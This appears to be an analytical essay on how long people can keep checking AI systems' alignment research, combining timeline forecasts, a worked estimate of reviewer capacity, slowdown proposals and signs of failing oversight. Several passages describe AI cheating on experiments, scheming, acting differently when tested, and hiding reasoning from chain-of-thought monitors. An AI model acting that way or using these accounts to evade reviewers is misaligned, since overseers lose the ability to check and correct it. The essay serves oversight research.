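Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long people will be able to check AI systems' alignment research. Forecasters have estimated when AI will far surpass people. Those estimates give an upper limit on how long checking can last, but they don't show when it will first fail.

### What forecasters expect

Ajeya Cotra's estimate comes closest, because it is a length of time that starts when AI takes over AI research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, she said that by default it might take about 12 months to get from that point to a superintelligence nobody can control. She reasons that once AI does the research, progress that would otherwise take 10 to 30 years might take a year or two, or even six months.

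Cotra wants companies to spend that window moving as much AI labour as they can from improving AI to protecting people from later systems. For this to work, the window has to last at least six months to a year, and AI has to be good at safety work by then. If AI were very good at improving AI but useless for anything else, it couldn't help with that protection before the window closed. She worries about this more for policy and moral philosophy than for technical safety research, much of which resembles ordinary machine learning.

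In a November 2026 interview, soon after he joined OpenAI's board, Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers proceed at full speed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, his main worry is the increasing automation of AI research.

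Other forecasts from that month vary widely. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. His opponent, Ege Erdil, gave about 20% and put his median for full automation at 2040. Jurkovic relies heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, as Kokotajlo's team did when it revised its forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

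Panels of forecasters expect much later dates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median as 2047. These dates assume that AI reaches this level this century. The superforecasters consider that 80% likely, so their median implies only about a 40% chance by 2047.

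Some of the panels' nearer-term forecasts already look too slow. The median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, as in the earlier example, the best models of November 2026 already have an 80% horizon of about ten hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that such forecasters also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These errors are a good reason to expect AI before 2050, but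 they don't show how long before, because automating whole occupations takes much more than doing well on benchmarks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly it changes society. They give no dates. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. When they tested whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

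Those rejections suggest that agents could not yet do the whole research job and that experts could still recognise bad work. They don't show how often experts would accept a paper that was wrong but convincing. The argument about slow-moving organisations is less reassuring inside an AI company, where managers can drop human review whenever they like.

#### Which forecasts concern checking?

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events people may mean when they discuss AI timelines, from the first system with a given ability to human extinction. The event closest to people losing the ability to check alignment research is when AI has taken over AI research and people are "functionally out of the loop". But people could stop taking part while they can still check the work, or stay involved and approve work they can't judge.

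| Forecaster | From | To | Estimate | What it implies for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI automates AI research | Uncontrollable superintelligence | About 12 months | Upper limit on the period for safety judgements |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | One in three within a year | At least that chance that useful checking ends within a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2050 | Very loose limit, since checking could fail decades earlier |
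| Kapoor and colleagues | – | – | No date | Evidence that AI can't yet do the whole research job |

Cotra's and Christiano's figures work as limits because checking a superintelligence's work is of little use once nobody can act on the result. People might still be able to confirm that a proof is correct after they have lost the ability to stop the system that wrote it.

### A worked estimate for two kinds of work

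An estimate of which failure comes first has to combine when the period starts, how fast AI progresses, how large a lead in ability reviewers can tolerate, and how much they can read. The example below does this for experiments with a fixed measure and for overall safety judgements, counting months from December 2026. It gives leads in Elo points and treats each point of general ability as worth one point in the contest between AI and reviewer.

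| Assumption | Experiments | Safety judgements | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The period starts when AI matches experts at | Improving a score that people have set | Making the judgement | Choice |
| AI's lead over reviewers today | 200 points | −100 points | Guess from recent results |
| Reviewers' advantage at equal ability | 800 points | 400 points | Guess, since nobody has measured it |
| Checking has failed when reviewers catch fewer than | 75% of cheating | 75% of serious errors | Choice |
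| Share of the work people have to read | 1% | 25% | Guess |
| AI gains on reviewers | 200 points a year (slow) or 400 (fast) | Same | Rough, from chatbot ratings |
| Output doubles every | 6 months (slow) or 3 (fast) | Same | Between growth in AI papers and in OpenAI's agent work |

The 1% is slightly more than the share of winning methods in Anthropic's August experiment (ten of 1,601), which leaves room for a random sample. The example also assumes that each kind of work has its own review team, that each team can read everything today, that the pace stays constant, and that people can follow the arguments at least until one of the other failures occurs.

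Reviewers catch 75% of problems when the AI's lead is 191 points smaller than their advantage. For experiments, their advantage is 800 points, so this happens at a lead of 609. AI is already 200 points ahead, and gaining the other 409 will take 25 months at the slow rate or 12 at the fast one. Reviewers run out of reading time later, because output has to double 6.6 times before they can read only 1% of it. The period therefore ends when reviewers miss too much cheating. It had started by April 2026, when Anthropic published its weak-to-strong result, so about eight months have already passed.

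AI is 100 points behind human reviewers on safety judgements, so the period starts in either three or six months. Reviewers would begin to miss too many errors once AI led them by 209 points. Before then, AI output will have doubled twice, and reviewers will be able to read at most a quarter of it.

| Months from December 2026 | Experiments, slow | Experiments, fast | Safety judgements, slow | Safety judgements, fast |
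|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −8 | −8 | 6 | 3 |
| Too much to read | 40 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Too many missed errors | 25 | 12 | 19 | 9 |
| **Length of the period** | **33** | **20** | **6** | **3** |

The result for safety judgements is within Cotra's limit of about a year, but most of the inputs are guesses, so the agreement doesn't confirm either estimate. Someone who agrees with the expert panels can assume much slower progress. If AI gains 50 points a year and output doubles every two years, all the remaining times are four times as long as in the slow case. The period for safety judgements would then start in two years and last for two years.

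#### Which assumption matters most?

Changing one assumption at a time in the slow case gives:

| Change | Experiments: time left | Safety judgements: length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 months | 6 months |
| Fast progress | 12 months | 3 months |
| Twice as many reviewers | 25 months | 12 months |
| Reviewers have to catch 90% | 13 months | 1 month |
| AI is 100 points weaker today | 31 months | 0 months |
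| Reviewers' advantage is 200 points smaller | 13 months | 2 weeks |
| Reviewers' advantage is 400 points smaller | 2 weeks | −11 months |

The estimate depends most on the size of the reviewers' advantage. If it is 400 points smaller than assumed, people are about to lose the ability to check experiments, and they lost the ability to check safety judgements before AI became good at making them. An error that large is quite possible. If we treat each success rate in Engels and colleagues' oversight games as the result of a single check, the overseer's advantage ranges from about zero, when containing an AI in a simulated company, to about 400 points, when judging a debate.

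Hiring more reviewers helps only where the limit is how much they can read. Doubling the team extends the time people can check safety judgements by six months, but adds nothing for experiments, because a bigger team would miss the same cheating. The time people can check safety judgements can also be shorter if AI is worse at making them. If AI is 200 points behind people instead of 100, it takes a year to catch up, and by then its other output has filled the reviewers' time.

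Assuming a constant pace is probably too optimistic. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, a company could begin in the slow case and end in the fast one.

### Slowing down

If a company reduces the pace to a fraction s of what it was, only the time still to come gets longer:

length = time already passed + time left ÷ s

Halving the pace at the start of a 12-month period extends it to 24 months, but halving it after nine months extends it to only 15, because only the remaining three months double. In the slow case, halving the pace today would add about 25 months to the period for experiments, and waiting a year would cut that gain in half.

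The period for safety judgements hasn't started yet. Halving the pace moves its start from month 6 to month 12 and its end from month 12 to month 24, so it lasts a year instead of six months. If the company returns to full speed when the period starts, the period still lasts only six months, and the extra time beforehand is useful only for preparation, such as training reviewers or improving their tools.

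What the company slows also matters. Suppose it halves the rate at which AI becomes more capable, but keeps adding copies, so that output still doubles every six months. AI then becomes good at safety judgements in month 12, just as reviewers run out of time to read the supporting work, so there is no period when both the AI is good at these judgements and reviewers can still read that work. A limit on training would therefore have to come with a limit on how much unread research the company relies on.

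#### What companies have proposed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower AI progress in two essays. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it now helps build its successors. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believes researchers can learn this from today's models, so even one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

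Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. A waiting period would give people time to test a new model before any research on its successor depended on it.

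*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long these measures would delay AI progress. If every improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two months later and top-expert-dominating AI about 3.5 to five months later. The gap between them would grow by roughly 1.5 to three months, which is approximate because it comes from subtracting medians. A 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

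Lifland supports the waiting period but considers it far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait more harshly. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once AI improves itself in earnest, and calculates that the waiting periods would still total just 12 weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's safety practices, which it hopes competitors will copy, are still woefully inadequate.

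OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has also written that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *An Alien Mind*), though he adds that no company can manage this alone. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI is meanwhile steering its research towards AI that improves itself. The promise also depends on OpenAI recognising when it needs to stop, which becomes harder as people lose the ability to check safety judgements.

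#### Pause now or later?

Christiano wants developers to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and methods from theft, because otherwise China could steal the technology partway through an intelligence explosion, and a company that saw its models going wrong could no longer risk slowing down. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) argues for a pause now on the grounds that researchers won't settle their main disagreements about AI risk until it is too late to change course. Jurkovic thinks that if the leading company hasn't solved alignment by the time AI takes over AI research, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or very aggressive slowing within the next six to 12 months.

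One objection to pausing now, from the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, is that people still won't understand what is at stake. Carlsmith would also save a limited slowdown for when AI can do more of the safety work. But by then, a company's reviewers may already have begun to miss errors.

Cotra would like the step from automated research to superintelligence to take 10 to 20 years instead of one. She prefers slow progress to a decade-long pause, because a restart could bring a sudden jump in ability. She also expects that if the companies' plan fails, it will most likely be because they never moved enough AI labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety, in which case slowing down would give people more time to check research but very little safety research to check.

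### Relying on AI after checking ends

Once people can't check a kind of work, they have to do without it, do it themselves or rely on the AI's judgement. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt sets out the conditions for relying on AI. He uses "full deference" to mean that AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, manage outside dangers and make the strategic decisions, and that people could not stop them if they turned out to be hostile.

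His basic condition is that the AIs aren't scheming. They also have to serve people's interests on huge, vague tasks whose results nobody can check, and be good at those tasks. Besides skill at AI research, the AIs need to foresee safety problems, make sound strategic decisions with little feedback and know when to stop increasing their own abilities. They should also stay under the control of some group of people, who would still make the long-term decisions about how to run the world.

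Greenblatt recommends deferring to AIs that are only just capable enough, and no smarter than the best human experts. Weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and they might still run more than 30 times as fast as people. They don't have to be perfect, because they could use that speed to make the next generation more trustworthy. He is fairly confident that this kind of self-correction is possible but doesn't know how hard it is to achieve. If the first AIs are good enough, he tentatively gives them more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead over competitors, such as one month. At 30 times human speed, each copy could do two and a half years of work in that month.

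That 90% depends on a good start, and most of the danger may come in getting that start. Greenblatt assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, and that the AIs don't behave differently when they recognise a test. People would have to establish both before deferring to the AIs, which is itself a safety judgement. In the worked estimate, people can check AI's help with such judgements for only three to six months. Greenblatt warns that deferring in a rush carries huge risks, and would much prefer to gain more time.

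People can start deferring to AI on different tasks at different times. In the slow case, they could rely on AI for safety judgements from month 12 and keep checking experiments until month 25. They could also make strategic decisions themselves until later AIs were good enough to take over. Greenblatt expects this to work only for a while, because people would eventually become too slow to keep up.

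### Signs that the period is closing

If reviewers used to catch 75% of planted errors and now catch 50%, checking has become less reliable, but a small test can fail to show a change of this size. With 20 planted errors and a true catch rate of 75%, reviewers will usually catch between 11 and 19. With 100, they will usually catch between 67 and 83. Even a large test can miss the subtler errors that models learn to make when trained on approval.

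Growing disagreement between reviewers is another sign. If two people judge independently whether a result is right, and each is correct with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Two reviewers making independent yes-or-no judgments agree 82% of the time when each is right 90% of the time, and 52% of the time when each is right 60% of the time. A company can measure agreement without knowing the right answers. But disagreement may also grow because the projects have become harder or the reviewers are new. And if the reviewers all read the same persuasive AI explanation, agreement can rise while accuracy falls.

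A company should also worry when its staff can follow a conclusion only through an AI's summary. To test for this, it could give some reviewers the full work and others only the summary, and compare their verdicts. It could also ask a reviewer to predict what would happen if one part of the experiment changed. A reviewer who understands the work should often get this right, while one who understands only the summary will be guessing. Neither test would reveal an experiment that the AI left out of both the summary and the full work.

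Cotra wants companies to report the share of their code changes that were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. She finds this more informative than the share AI wrote because it also shows how much the company defers to AI. It measures what people do rather than what they could do, so it can rise while people are still able to check the changes. It can also stay low if employees approve changes they barely read. She also wants companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, so that outsiders know about strong unreleased models.

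Many companies also monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz summarises Pachocki as saying that this monitoring is gradually becoming less effective. Fewer alerts could mean that the model behaves better, or that it has stopped writing down reasoning that would reveal its misbehaviour. To tell these apart, a company can train a test model to misbehave in a known way and check whether the monitor still detects it. But a model that hides its reasoning in some new way could still go undetected.

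All these signs take time to measure. In the fast case, the period for safety judgements lasts three months, so a company that plants errors once a quarter might get only one result during that period.
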